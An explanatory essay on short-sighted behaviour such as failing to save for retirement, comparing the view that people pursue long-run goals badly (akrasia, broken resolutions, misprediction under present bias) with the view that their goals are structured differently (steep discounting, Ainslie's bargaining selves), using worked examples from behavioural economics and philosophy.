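# Short-sighted behaviour: irrationality or a different structure of goals

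## Short-sighted behaviour and the two explanations of it

Short-sighted behaviour, which economists also call myopia, means choosing a smaller, sooner benefit over a larger, later one. The term doesn't imply any particular cause. Failing to save for retirement is a standard example. A woman says she wants to save for her old age and will start next month. When next month comes, she spends her whole pay and again says she will start the month after. This goes on for years, although her income stays the same and she learns nothing new about pensions.

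One explanation is that she has a long-run goal and pursues it badly. She wants a comfortable old age and knows that saving is how to get one, but she does not save. Philosophers call this instrumental irrationality, the failure to take the means that serve one's own goals, given one's beliefs. It is closely related to akrasia, or weakness of will, which is acting intentionally against one's own judgement of what is best.

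The other explanation is that her goals have a different structure from the one her words suggest. She may value a comfortable old age and also, in any given month, value that month's pleasures above those of any later month. Spending on payday then serves what she values on payday. In some versions, her goals also concern which options she has, so that having a temptation within reach in itself makes her worse off.

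People often confuse three claims about a person who says she wants to save for old age but saves little. The first is that she has no long-run goal and talks about saving only because sensible adults are expected to. The second is that she would like a comfortable old age but cares more about this month's restaurant meals. The third is that the goal matters a lot to her but doesn't guide what she does with her pay. She is pursuing a goal badly only in the third case. If the goal is missing or weak, her spending doesn't conflict with any of her own goals.

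Many people are like her. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2002), in *Defined Contribution Pensions*, surveyed employees of a large American food company and checked their answers against the records of its 401(k) plan, a workplace retirement account funded from employees' wages. Of every 100 respondents, 68 said they were saving too little. Of those 68, 24 planned to raise their contributions in the next few months, and 3 of the 24 had done so four months later. Those who said they saved too little did save less than those who thought their rate was about right, paying in 5.8 per cent of their income on average against 9.0 per cent. But the survey had only 195 usable responses, so only six or seven people followed through. Choi and colleagues also warn that it is unclear what respondents mean when they say they save too little or intend to save more.

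*Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that the goal exists. It describes another large employer that at first required new employees to state a contribution rate by a deadline, and later let them enrol whenever they liked. Three months into the job, participation was 28 percentage points higher under the deadline. Employees without a deadline took two and a half years to reach that level. Beshears and colleagues consider this consistent with the hypothesis that most employees believe they should save but put off enrolling. The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that these people had no wish to save. It is weaker evidence on whether their goal is weak, or strong but failing to guide their behaviour, because even a weak wish to save may be enough when employees have to fill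 in the form anyway.

### Discount functions

Economists make "weight" precise with a discount function, which gives the weight an agent attaches to a benefit as a function of its delay. In the standard model the weight shrinks by the same factor with every period:

U = u(now) + δ·u(1 period later) + δ²·u(2 periods later) + …

Here U is the value of the whole stream of benefits as the agent sees it today, u is the utility she gets in a given period, and δ (delta) is a number between 0 and 1. A δ of 0.9 means that each further period of delay reduces the value by a tenth. This is exponential discounting, which Crawford (2015), in *Present-Bias and Time-Inconsistency I*, traces to Frank Ramsey in 1928 and Paul Samuelson in 1937. Under this model, the agent would give up the same amount to avoid a day's delay whenever that day falls. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) point out that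 the model assumes a single discount rate captures all the disparate motives behind choices over time. A low δ could reflect indifference to old age, for example, or doubt about living that long.

The main rival adds one parameter, β (beta):

U = u(now) + β·[δ·u(1 period later) + δ²·u(2 periods later) + …]

The factor β applies once to everything in the future. If β is 1, the formula is the same as exponential discounting, but if β is below 1, the present gets extra weight, which economists call present bias. The weight falls from 1 to βδ over the first period of delay and is then multiplied by δ for each further period. This is called quasi-hyperbolic discounting because it imitates a hyperbola, a curve that drops steeply at first and then flattens out. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the formula in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of the next, and later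 economists applied it to the successive periods of one person's life. According to Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, it is now the most common model of choices over time in behavioural economics.

### A preference reversal

Suppose that each extra dollar adds the same utility and that people enjoy money on the day they get it. An agent makes two choices today. The first is between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, and the second is between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days.

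| Discounting (per day) | Choice | Value of $100 | Value of $110 | She takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.7, δ = 1 | today or tomorrow | 100 | 77 | $100 |
| β = 0.7, δ = 1 | in 30 or 31 days | 70 | 77 | $110 |
| β = 1, δ = 0.9 | today or tomorrow | 100 | 99 | $100 |
| β = 1, δ = 0.9 | in 30 or 31 days | 4.24 | 4.20 | $100 |

With β at 0.7, $110 tomorrow is worth 77, so she prefers $100 today. When both sums are a month away, β shrinks both, and she prefers the larger one, which is worth 77 against 70. If her β stays the same, the values on the thirtieth day are again 100 and 77, and she takes the $100 she had meant to pass up. An exponential discounter never has this preference reversal, because thirty days of delay multiply the values of both sums by the same number, 0.9 to the power of 30, so their order stays the same. In general, the reversal requires δ to be above 100/110, or about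 0.91, and βδ to be below it, which is impossible when β is 1.

The two agents make the same choice today but weigh the distant future very differently. The exponential discounter gives a benefit one year away a weight of about 0.00000000000000002, so she has practically no long-run goals. The present-biased agent gives a benefit thirty years away a weight of 0.7, the same weight she gives a benefit tomorrow. A single short-sighted act is therefore almost no evidence of how much weight an agent gives a long-run goal.

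The value 0.7 is only for illustration, but it lies within the range of estimates that Ericson and Laibson report. One study of saving and spending over the life cycle estimated β at 0.5. A laboratory study estimated it at 0.89 for unpleasant work and 0.97 for money.

The gap between work and money in that laboratory study points to a weakness of the example. In these models, a benefit is a pleasure or a pain at a certain time, not a payment. Ramsey made this distinction in 1928. Someone who can borrow $100 until tomorrow for less than $10 should choose the $110 and borrow, however impatient she is for pleasure. So the reversal rules out a constant discount rate only if we assume that people consume the money when it arrives, that the later payment is as certain as the sooner one, and that the agent's circumstances are the same on both days. A woman whose rent is due this afternoon may take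 the $100 for that reason alone.

Food is harder to save than money, and experimenters have found reversals there too. Ericson and Laibson's leading example is a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen. Participants chose a snack a week ahead, and on the day they were unexpectedly allowed to choose again. Among those who made both choices soon after lunch, 26 per cent picked an unhealthy snack in advance and 70 per cent did so on the day. Among those who made both choices late in the afternoon, when they were presumably hungrier, the figures were 78 and 92 per cent. Ericson and Laibson call this a strong reversal because the same people faced the same decision twice. They call the reversal in the $100 and $110 example semi-strong, because both questions were asked on one day, and a reversal found by comparing different people weak.

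None of this settles whether the agent errs. In every row of the table she takes the option with the higher U at the moment of choosing, so by that standard she makes no mistake. The same formula and predicted choices are compatible with both explanations. The 0.7 may measure how far her conduct falls short of her real goals, which have a β of 1, or it may be part of what she values, in which case her goals have a different structure. Philosophers call caring less about a benefit because it is further off "near bias", and discuss whether it is itself a defect of reason. Ericson and Laibson add that a reversal need not involve a change of mind. A woman may always hold that fruit is the better choice when there is no chocolate in the house, and that chocolate is the better choice when there is, because resisting it is unpleasant.

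### Inconsistent plans

The puzzle about the saver is older than the β formula. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, was the first to analyse it as a problem of planning, though he credited Samuelson, Friedrich Hayek and Maurice Allais with earlier hints. He imagined a person who has a fixed stock of goods to consume over some years and picks the schedule that looks best today. He concluded that, in general, she will not keep to it if she is free to reconsider, even when her desires and her means turn out exactly as she expected.

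Strotz distinguished two ways in which a date can matter. A man may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, a reason that stays the same as the day approaches. Or he may give the day a certain weight because it is so many months away, and this weight changes as time passes. Only the second kind of weight can make him abandon a plan. For a plan to survive, the relative weight of any two future dates must stay the same as the present moves forward, and Strotz proved that discounting at a constant rate is the only kind of discounting by distance that guarantees this. He gave the example of a person who decides in 1956 how to divide her consumption between 1957 and 1958. With β in the formula, 1958 weighs δ times as much as 1957 when she looks ahead from 1956, but only βδ times as much once 1957 has arrived. She then consumes more in 1957 than she had planned, simply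 because a year has passed.

Strotz thought it very human for someone who decides to save more to plan on starting next month, after first satisfying some current desires. He saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person whose plans conflict over time, and he thought it irrational to stick to an old plan only because it had once been the best. In his view, rationality requires a person to take the coming conflict into account. He called someone who fails to see it a spendthrift. Someone who does see it can precommit by removing her later options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz had his own nine-month salary paid out over twelve months, although he could have used the interest. If she cannot precommit, she can plan consistently by choosing the best plan among those she will actually carry out.

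### Naive and sophisticated agents

Economists now call a present-biased agent naive if she expects to be free of the bias in future, and sophisticated if she predicts her later choices correctly. Adding numbers to the saver's case illustrates the difference. (The example follows one about exercise and napping in Ericson and Laibson.) Suppose that starting to save reduces her enjoyment by 80 units in the month she starts and increases it by 100 units in old age, with β at 0.7 and δ at 1. Starting this month is worth −80 + 0.7 × 100 = −10, while starting next month is worth 0.7 × (−80 + 100) = 14. She therefore prefers to start next month, and sincerely intends to. A month later the calculation is the same, so she again prefers to wait.

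If she is naive, she believes that next month she will have a β of 1, find a net gain of 20, and save. Her announcement is an honest forecast that turns out false. Someone in her position who is only partly naive will make the same forecast if she expects her future β to be above 0.8. A sophisticated saver knows that next month's figure will be −10 again, so she cannot sincerely keep predicting that she will start then. She may look for a way to bind herself, or she may stop promising. With the same β, she still spends on payday unless something prevents her.

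If the saver in the example means what she says, she therefore mispredicts her own behaviour month after month, despite plenty of evidence to correct her. Her beliefs are at fault, but this does not show that her spending is irrational. Instrumental irrationality means failing to serve one's goals given one's beliefs, and a naive agent who believes that a month's delay will do her little harm may be serving her goals well.

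### "Bias" or "focus"

Some economists avoid the term "present bias" because, as Ericson and Laibson write, "bias implies a prejudgment that the behavior is a mistake." They use "present focus" instead, and say an agent has present-focused preferences if she is more likely to choose an immediately enjoyable action now than she would be if all the consequences of all her options were delayed by the same amount of time. This definition covers quasi-hyperbolic discounters, people who find it painful to resist immediate temptations, people who reasonably doubt that a promised reward will arrive, and people who misjudge lengths of time. *Bringing present bias back to the present* (Direr, 2020) keeps the older term but narrows it to the overweighting of immediate costs and benefits relative to those at any point in the future, separating it from choice reversal and from impatience that declines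 with delay. The β formula produces all three together, which makes them easy to confuse. "Present bias" remains the usual name for a β below 1, and it can be used without deciding whether such a β is an error.

Ericson and Laibson sort the rival models by two properties. The first is whether the agent would want to restrict her own later options, which an observer can in principle learn from her choices. The second is whether her preferences at different dates agree when the circumstances are the same. They say that binding choices do not reveal this, so someone has to ask her. Both explanations already account for the saver's spending, which her bank statements record, and for her promises, which her friends can confirm. An observer would need to learn something else about her, by watching or asking, to tell whether she is pursuing a goal badly or has a different kind of goal.

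## The view that agents with long-run goals pursue them badly

The saver's friends may have more evidence of her goal than her promises. Suppose she has drawn up a budget, spent a Sunday comparing pension plans and given up a holiday to clear a debt, and her balance upsets her every December. If she only pretended to care about old age, she would have no reason to do most of this in private. On the view that she pursues a real goal badly, her plans, effort and regret all come from that goal, but something goes wrong between the goal and what she does on payday.

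Effort is the best of these signs, because she has to give something up at the time. Regret is a weaker sign, because once she has eaten the restaurant meals she can wish she had saved the money, even if she valued the meals more when she ordered them. Defenders of the view also need to explain what goes wrong, and they can point to at least three faults: acting against one's own judgement, mispredicting one's later choices, and never working out which steps a goal requires.

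### Acting against one's better judgement

On payday the saver may think it would be better to put the money away, but spend it anyway. Philosophers have long doubted that anyone can do this freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) begins with Plato's Socrates, who held that nobody who believes a better course is open to him will carry on with a worse one. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare reached a similar conclusion in the 1950s. He thought that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to save accepts the command "Let me save", and that anyone who sincerely accepts a command obeys it if she can. So a saver who spends the money either could not help it or did not really think she ought to save. In the second case, she may have meant only that most people would say she ought to.

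Both of Hare's cases exist, but they don't seem to cover everyone. J. L. Austin imagined a college dinner with one portion of an ice-cream dessert for each guest, where he takes two without snatching them or wolfing them down. He observed that people often give in to temptation calmly. A calm diner who thinks he is doing wrong fits neither of Hare's descriptions.

Donald Davidson tried in 1970 to explain how such acts are possible. On his definition, a person acts akratically if she does something intentionally, believes that an alternative is open to her, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. He was certain that people do this. The puzzle is that two plausible principles seem to rule it out. Applied to the saver, they are:

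- If she wants to save more than she wants to spend, and believes she is free to do either, then she will save if she does either intentionally.
- If she judges that saving would be better than spending, then she wants to save more than she wants to spend.

Together they imply that she will never intentionally spend while judging that saving would be better.

Davidson's solution distinguishes judging that saving is better "all things considered" from concluding that saving *is* better. The saver begins with judgements that each rest on one reason. Saving looks better in light of her old age, while spending looks better in light of a friend's birthday dinner. She then weighs her reasons together and finds that saving looks better in light of all of them, but she has not yet concluded that it is better. The Encyclopedia compares her to a detective who sees that the evidence so far points to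 Colonel Mustard but has not concluded that he is guilty. Davidson's two principles apply only to the conclusion, so a saver who has not reached it can spend without contradicting herself.

She is still irrational, in his view, because to be rational, people must do what they judge best given all the relevant reasons they have. She has a reason to go to the dinner but, by her own judgment, no reason to go *rather than* save, so she cannot make sense of what she does.

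As Tenenbaum notes, many philosophers reject Davidson's view that the weak-willed person accepts an unconditional judgement in favour of what she does. Michael Bratman's counterexample is Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine although he has to get up early with a clear head. A friend asks how he can think it best to drink. Sam replies that he doesn't think that. He says he isn't stupid and that it would be best to stop, but he is drinking anyway. He seems to have reached an unconditional judgement that stopping is best and to be acting against it, which Davidson's principles imply is impossible.

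Alfred Mele allows for cases like Sam's. He argues that the strength of a desire can be out of proportion to how highly the person rates the thing desired, and that one cause is that the reward seems near. This would explain short-sighted behaviour directly. In terms of the β formula, the saver's judgement has a β of 1, while the desires that move her have a β of 0.7. The economist George Akerlof gave a similar account of procrastination in 1991. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin 1999) summarises his view as being that costs incurred today seem larger than they are according to the person's true preferences. On such accounts, however, a desire that overpowers the saver's judgement may look like a compulsion, and she would then again be one of Hare's people who cannot help what they do.

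Other philosophers accept that akrasia occurs but deny that it is always irrational. Nomy Arpaly gives the example of Emily, who has always thought it best to take a doctorate in chemistry. During the programme she grows restless and sad, her talents don't suit the work, and one day she quits on impulse, still believing that she ought to stay. Arpaly thinks that Emily acts rationally without knowing it, because leaving fits far more of her beliefs and desires than staying does. Defenders of the traditional view reply that anyone who ignores her own conclusion about what she ought to do has reasoned badly, even if things turn out well.

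The saver could be like Emily. If she got her belief about pensions from an advertisement and has a sick child to look after, her spending may serve most of what she cares about. Akrasia is a conflict between an act and a judgement, and it means pursuing a goal badly only if the judgement reflects her goals better than the act does.

### Breaking a resolution

Many savers who break their plans are not akratic, because they still do what they judge best at the time. For example, a woman might plan to save but change her mind before she is paid, so that on payday she thinks it best to spend now and start saving next month.

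Richard Holton argued in 1999 that when ordinary people speak of weakness of will, they usually mean a failure to stick to an intention. The intentions he has in mind are resolutions, which people form in order to hold out against inclinations they expect to feel later. For example, someone resolves on Monday to run five miles on Tuesday because she expects to feel lazy. She is weak-willed if she drops the plan because she feels lazy, even if she has persuaded herself by then that running is a bad idea, but not if she drops it because she has broken her leg. A review of Holton's later book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his definition of weakness of will as the "unreasonable revision of a contrary inclination defeating intention" in response to those inclinations.

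This offers an answer to Strotz, who thought it irrational to keep to an old plan only because it had once been the best. The saver who resolved last month to start saving today did so because she expected to be tempted on payday. She has already allowed for the temptation she now feels, so it gives her no new information, whereas a burst boiler would.

The difficulty is deciding which revisions are "unreasonable". Holton accepts that no purely descriptive test can separate weakness from a sensible change of mind. His example is someone who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. Alison McIntyre points out that when this person gives in and drinks, an attempt at self-management has failed, but keeping the resolution would have been much worse. So anyone who calls the saver weak-willed in Holton's sense must first decide that she ought to have kept her resolution.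 Someone who thinks she values each month's pleasures most when the month arrives will say that she had good reason to revise it.

Holton has since changed his view. May and Holton (2012), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, ran experiments on how people use the term and concluded that it covers a cluster of cases with no single defining feature. They add that people who act against their judgement tend to abandon a resolution as well. Still, an observer can establish akrasia only by knowing what the saver thinks while she is paying for dinner, whereas establishing a broken resolution requires knowing what she resolved last month and why.

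### Mispredicting one's own later choices

The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin show how much damage a false belief about oneself can do. In their example, a person has to write a report for work on one of the next four Saturdays, and she will miss the film showing that day. The cinema is showing a mediocre film on the first Saturday, a good one on the second, a great one on the third, and the best of all, a film with Johnny Depp, on the fourth. She values the films at 3, 5, 8 and 13, so this is how much she gives up by writing the report on each day. The reward, *v*, comes later at work and is the same whenever she writes it. She cannot bind herself to a date, and if she has not written the report by the fourth Saturday, she must do it then. There is no long-run discounting, so δ is 1.

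On any Saturday she compares two values:

Write it now: β·*v* − cost today

Write it later: β·(*v* − cost on the later day)

The term β·*v* is the same whether she writes the report now or later, so it doesn't affect her choice. She writes it now if today's cost is at most β times the cost on the day she would otherwise write it. When β is 1/2, she gives later costs half the weight of today's.

| Saturday | Cost | Consistent agent (β = 1) | Naive agent (β = 1/2) | Sophisticated agent (β = 1/2) |
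|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 against 5: writes | 3 against 2.5: waits | 3 against 2.5: waits |
| 2 | 5 | | 5 against 4: waits | 5 against 6.5: writes |
| 3 | 8 | | 8 against 6.5: waits | (8 against 6.5: would wait) |
| 4 | 13 | | must write | (would have to write) |

The consistent agent compares 3 with 5, 8 and 13 and writes the report on the first Saturday.

The naive agent believes that from next week she will choose as the consistent agent would. On the first Saturday, she expects to write the report on the second and miss a film worth 5. She discounts that loss to 2.5, which is less than the 3 she would lose by missing today's film, so she goes to the cinema. On the second Saturday, she expects to write the report on the third, and she goes to the cinema again because she discounts the loss of 8 to 4, which is less than 5. On the third Saturday, she can only put the report off until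 the fourth. She discounts the loss of 13 to 6.5, which is less than 8, so she waits again and misses the best film.

The sophisticated agent, who foresees her own choices, reasons backwards from the end. She knows that on the third Saturday she would compare 8 with 6.5 and wait, so if she has not written the report by the end of the second Saturday, she will write it on the fourth. On the second Saturday she therefore compares 5 with 6.5 and writes it. On the first Saturday she knows that if she waits, she will write it the next week. The 5 she would face then counts as 2.5 now, against 3 for writing it today, so she can safely put it off once.

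Without the extra weight on the present, the consistent agent loses 3, the naive agent 13 and the sophisticated agent 5. The naive agent therefore loses 10 more than the consistent one. Her false belief accounts for 8 of the 10, since the sophisticated agent has the same preferences and loses only 2 more than the consistent one. The result is also bad by the naive agent's own short-sighted standard, so even if a β of 1/2 is part of what she values, she has served those values badly. On the first Saturday, a loss of 13 three weeks away counts as 6.5, more than twice the loss of 3 she refused to accept.

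The bias need not be large. Suppose a task gets 5 per cent more unpleasant every week and β is 0.9. A naive agent weighs next week's unpleasantness at 0.9 × 1.05, or 94.5 per cent of today's, so she always prefers to wait one more week. If she has a year to do the task, it ends up more than twelve times as unpleasant as it was at the start. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that if neither a task's unpleasantness nor its reward can exceed X, a naive agent who keeps postponing an unpleasant task can lose almost 2X, however close β is to 1. A sophisticated agent with a β of 0.9 can lose at most about a ninth of X.

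One objection is that people would learn. The saver has broken her promise many times, and by now she should expect to break it again. O'Donoghue and Rabin think this is partly right, but they doubt that learning solves the problem, because people often fail to apply general lessons to the case in front of them. Most people know that their projects take longer than they expect, for example, but are still too optimistic about the current one. O'Donoghue and Rabin believe that people are partly naive and partly sophisticated, and experimenters have since gathered evidence on this question.

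But correct foresight does not always help. O'Donoghue and Rabin change the example so that the person has a coupon for one film and must choose which Saturday to use it. The pleasure is now immediate. The consistent agent waits for the best film, worth 13. The naive agent passes up the first two films because she expects to hold out for the last, but she gives in on the third Saturday, when 8 now beats 13 a week later, which counts as 6.5. The sophisticated agent foresees that she would give in on the third Saturday, so on the second she would take 5 now over 8 later, which counts as 4. She foresees this too, so on the first she takes 3 now over 5 later, which counts as 2.5, and uses her coupon on the mediocre film. She does worse than the naive agent even though she has made no false prediction. If she has pursued a goal badly, the fault must lie in her β or in her inability to bind herself.

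### Never turning a goal into steps

Someone may be patient, resolute and realistic about herself and still fail to reach her goal because she has never asked what it requires. Anna Salamon made this argument in *Humans are not automatically strategic* (2010), a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. She was replying to a post about a man who wants only to become a great comedian and prepares by watching re-runs of the cartoon *Garfield and Friends*. Salamon thought his behaviour could be explained without a hidden motive, such as a fear of success. She compared it to an eight-year-old failing a calculus test because most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides him to the right ones. She argued that most ways of pursuing a goal are also ineffective, and that neither evolution nor culture has pushed people hard towards the few that work.

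She granted that people have goals in some limited senses. They tell themselves and others that they are aiming at something, they look for activities that suit the role, and they sometimes feel glad or disappointed at the result. But they do not automatically:

- ask themselves what they are trying to achieve
- ask how they could tell whether they had achieved it, and how to track their progress
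- become curious about information that would help, and gather it
- test different methods, including unfamiliar ones, and put most of their effort into those that work best
- check that the goal is really theirs and that they want it enough
- arrange their surroundings and company so that they keep going when tempted or frustrated

Instead, people act from habit or impulse, or choose something that feels related to the goal. The comedian's cartoons are about comedy and pleasant to watch today. A saver might likewise read articles about money every weekend without working out how much she will need at seventy.

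Salamon suggests that this happens because the verbal part of the mind reasons much better than the motivational systems that drive behaviour. She knew that the glass floor of a tall building would hold her and that ice cream was unhealthy, but knowing this did not by itself change what she felt drawn to do. She guessed that perhaps 5 per cent of people could see the use of her list once someone pointed it out, but gave no data for the figure.

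Salamon's argument also applies to the rival explanation, that people's behaviour serves goals other than the ones they profess. If it did, it ought to serve those goals well, and she thought it served no goals particularly well. Many people who spend their Saturdays "enjoying themselves" never check which of their pastimes they enjoy, though someone who valued present pleasure above everything else would have good reason to find out. In a later forum discussion, one participant extended the point to the theory that people secretly care only about status, observing that people seldom plan for status any better than they plan for their health. Another objected that many people do plan for both, by going through law or medical school, watching their weight and having regular check-ups. He added that if goals influenced conduct as little as Salamon's side supposed, it would be hard to see what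 goals were for.

Some readers of the original post also objected that Salamon had mistaken saving effort for failure. Finding the best method takes time, and a quick guess is often good enough. People also leave much of their reasoning to those around them. Someone who starts a long degree without comparing salaries may be relying on other people's respect for it, which is an easily available and fairly good sign of its value. One reply was that social advice changes slowly while jobs and technology change fast, so a few hours of research can still be well worth the time. Another reader pointed out that people plan competently for many ordinary aims. For example, someone who wants new shoes will think of a closer shop without any training.

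These objections narrow the range of cases that Salamon's explanation covers. It is most plausible where the stakes are high, the research takes little effort and nobody nearby has done it. Retirement saving often meets these conditions. The deadline that Beshears and colleagues studied fits her account, because the form made new employees answer a question they might never have asked themselves. It fits O'Donoghue and Rabin's account equally well, because the deadline removed the option of enrolling next month. Someone who does all that Salamon recommends may still seem short-sighted if their picture of the distant future is too vague to guide them.

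### Whether errors can be made to fit any behaviour

A critic may object that appeals to error explain too much, because an observer can account for anything the saver does by naming a goal and a mistake that together produce it. If she spends, the observer can say that she wants to save but is weak. If she saves so hard that she sits in an unheated flat, the observer can say that she wants comfort but is too strict with herself. "Weakness of will" would then only name the gap between what she does and what the observer thinks she wants. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin have studied what an observer must assume in order to infer a mistake from a choice.

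O'Donoghue and Rabin's own model partly supports the critic. In another of their examples, a person with a β of 1/2 has to write a paper over a weekend. The paper will be worth 12 if she writes it on Friday night and 18 if she writes it on Saturday or Sunday. The sports broadcasts she would miss are worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. A consistent agent writes the paper on Saturday. A sophisticated agent knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday, so she writes it on Friday to avoid that delay. With suitable numbers and beliefs, a bias towards the present can make people do an unpleasant task too early as well as too late.

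The assumption that people do not err has the same weakness. In *Weakness of will. The limitations of revealed preference theory*, Ostapiuk (2022) argues that the tradition in economics that equates a person's preferences with her choices leaves no room for weakness of will. He says it takes as an axiom that people do what is best for them, which makes that claim a tautology. O'Donoghue and Rabin say that those who insist on consistent preferences often have to contrive explanations after the fact. They cite Carolyn Fischer's finding that an agent with consistent preferences would procrastinate as people do only if she had an absurd discount factor or if delay did her implausibly little harm.

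A better reply to the critic is that a precisely stated fault predicts behaviour in situations other than the one that suggested it. Suppose the naive agent learns in advance that she cannot work on the second Saturday. She would not have written the report that day anyway, so the news should make no difference. But on the first Saturday, the later day with the lowest cost is now the third, whose cost of 8 counts as 4. That is more than the cost of 3 for writing the report at once, so she writes it then instead of on the fourth Saturday. A consistent agent who preferred the fourth Saturday to the first would still prefer it. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that for any β below 1, naive and sophisticated agents will both sometimes change their choice when they lose an option they would not have taken.

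They also describe a naive agent with three chances to do a task. The first costs nothing and brings a later reward of 1, the second costs 5 and brings a later reward of 8, and the third costs 1 and brings nothing. With β at 1/2, she skips the first chance because she expects to take the second. When the second comes, the cost of 5 outweighs a reward that now counts as 4, so she delays again and ends up doing the task at a cost of 1 for no reward. No agent with consistent preferences would do this, whatever her discount rate. In a later paper, which The Motley Fool's *Investing Can't Wait* quotes, they predict that an employee might join a pension plan at once if it offered a single investment, but delay if it offered a menu, because she keeps planning to work out the best choice soon.

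Such predictions can fail, which answers the objection that the theory fits any behaviour. They work best for misprediction, because an observer can ask the agent on the first Saturday when she will write the report and then see whether she writes it then. They don't settle whether a β below 1 is itself a mistake. O'Donoghue and Rabin measure losses from the long-run perspective, which is what a person would want for herself before any of the dates was near. They consider this the natural standard in most situations but admit that welfare comparisons are problematic in principle when a person's preferences at different times conflict.

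They give the example of someone who gets fat from eating potato chips. She may have a harmful self-control problem, in which case she buys too many chips at the going price, or she may enjoy the chips more than she minds the weight, in which case she buys the right amount. They consider both explanations reasonable.

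## The view that agents have goals of a different structure

If the woman with the potato chips enjoys them more than she minds the weight, she is not making a mistake. The saver may be like her, in which case her friends have misdescribed her goals. She does want a comfortable old age, as she says, but she hasn't said how much of this month's pleasure she would give up for it, whether her answer changes on payday, or whether having a restaurant across the street matters to her. An observer who knew these details might find that spending serves her goals best.

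Two observations initially support this view. First, people who neglect the distant future are often good at getting what they want today. The saver may find the best table in town at a fair price yet never manage to open a pension account. It would be odd if her competence failed only when a goal was far away. Second, she has kept behaving this way despite years of feedback. People tend to correct mistakes that are harmful and easy to notice, but they have no reason to correct a preference. Neither point is decisive, because O'Donoghue and Rabin's naive agent also keeps repeating her mistake, and Salamon doubted that people pursue even their pleasures well.

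The saver's sincerity is harder to explain. A defender of the view has to say how the saver can honestly value the later benefit and still pass it up. At least four goal structures would allow this.

### Steep but constant discounting

The simplest structure is a low δ with no extra weight on the present. Suppose each year of delay reduces the weight the saver gives a benefit by a tenth. A benefit thirty years away then keeps about 4 per cent of its weight. If saving means giving up 80 units of enjoyment now for 100 in old age, the 100 count as about 4, so by her own standard she would be foolish to save.

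Yet she still values a comfortable old age at 4. She would gladly take it if she had to give up nothing for it, and she would sign a form to get it if signing were only 3 units of bother. She is telling the truth when she tells a friend that she would like to be comfortable at seventy. Spending serves the goals she has, though whether anyone may reasonably care so little about her own old age is a separate question.

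This structure cannot explain why she promises to start next month. Saving next month looks almost as bad to her today as saving now, so she would not plan to do it. She might plan to save when she is much older. If her last chance to save came two years before the benefit, she would value the 100 at 81 and pay the 80. She could foresee this thirty years ahead and, because she discounts at a constant rate, would keep to the plan.

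Steep discounting describes people who save little and do not say they will soon save more. In Choi and colleagues' survey, most of the employees who said they saved too little had no plan to raise their contributions soon, and some of them may simply have given retirement little weight. Steep discounting describes the rest poorly, because they planned to raise their contributions soon and mostly did not.

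### Successive selves that bargain

The psychiatrist George Ainslie, who demonstrated preference reversals in pigeons in the 1970s, explains failed plans as the result of competition between a person's interests. He uses "interest" to mean a tendency to pursue a certain reward. He thinks that a person has her goals at a particular time, and that what she does depends on which interest wins at that time of day.

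A review of Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates this with the writer John Cheever, who made plans in the morning for a productive evening and then frustrated them in the afternoon by drinking. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Ainslie holds that value falls with delay along a hyperbola:

value now = size of the reward / (1 + k × delay)

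Here k measures impatience. Suppose k is 0.2 per hour, a drink at 5 p.m. is worth 6 when he has it, and a good evening's work is worth 10 when he finishes at 10 p.m.

| When he compares them | Drink | Evening's work | He prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m. | 2.31 | 2.78 | work |
| 2.30 p.m. | 4.00 | 4.00 | neither |
| 5 p.m. | 6.00 | 5.00 | drink |
| 5 p.m., for today and the next four days together | 8.29 | 8.41 | work |

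A man who sincerely prefers at nine in the morning to work that evening may just as sincerely prefer at five to drink instead. Each time, he favours what he values most at that moment. An observer can say that drinking defeats his goals only by giving his morning preference priority over his later one.

Economists who model such a person often treat his selves at different times as players in a game. In their survey *Who Are I*, He and Zhou (2021) write that it is hard, and perhaps meaningless, to rank the naive agent, the agent who binds himself and the agent who plans around his later choices. They see no uniform criterion for comparing the three.

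Ainslie's selves can also reach a kind of agreement, as the last row of the table shows. If the man at 5 p.m. chooses for five days at once, work has the higher value, 8.41 to 8.29. His discount curve is flatter for the four later days, so he prefers the larger reward on those days, and together they outweigh today's preference for the drink. Grouping choices would make no difference to someone who discounted at a constant rate. If he preferred one drink to one evening's work, he would prefer five drinks to five evenings' work.

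However, he need not choose for all five days at once. He could drink today and work on the other four, which is worth 9.41, more than either the abstinence row or the indulgence row. Tomorrow he will face the same temptation to make an exception. Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but all of them lose if all cheat. The man's selves cannot punish each other, since the earlier ones are gone by the time the later ones act. They keep to the bargain because he habitually predicts his own behaviour from what he has just done. If he drinks today, he will expect to drink tomorrow too, so he stands to lose the other four evenings as well as this one.

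Ainslie calls the terms of such bargains personal rules, such as "No drinking before dinner". A rule gives a single drink a significance it would not have by itself, because breaking the rule once damages the person's confidence that he will keep it. Holton's resolutions work differently, by the person declining to reopen the question. Ainslie classes that as suppression and thinks it cannot last long, because people eventually look again at what they are missing. A person with a rule can look at the drink and still find that he has more to lose by taking it.

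Loopholes in her rule may explain how the saver can sincerely aim to save and still have an empty account. Ainslie notes that people can propose an exception at the moment of choice, such as a cigarette on a birthday, as long as they can tell it apart from an excuse that would come up too often. The saver might have a friend's birthday in March, a sale in April and a bad week at work in May. On each payday she can spend without admitting that she has abandoned the rule. If the exceptions become too common and she stops believing in the rule, she has no credibility left to lose, and she again weighs each dinner against only a single month's saving.

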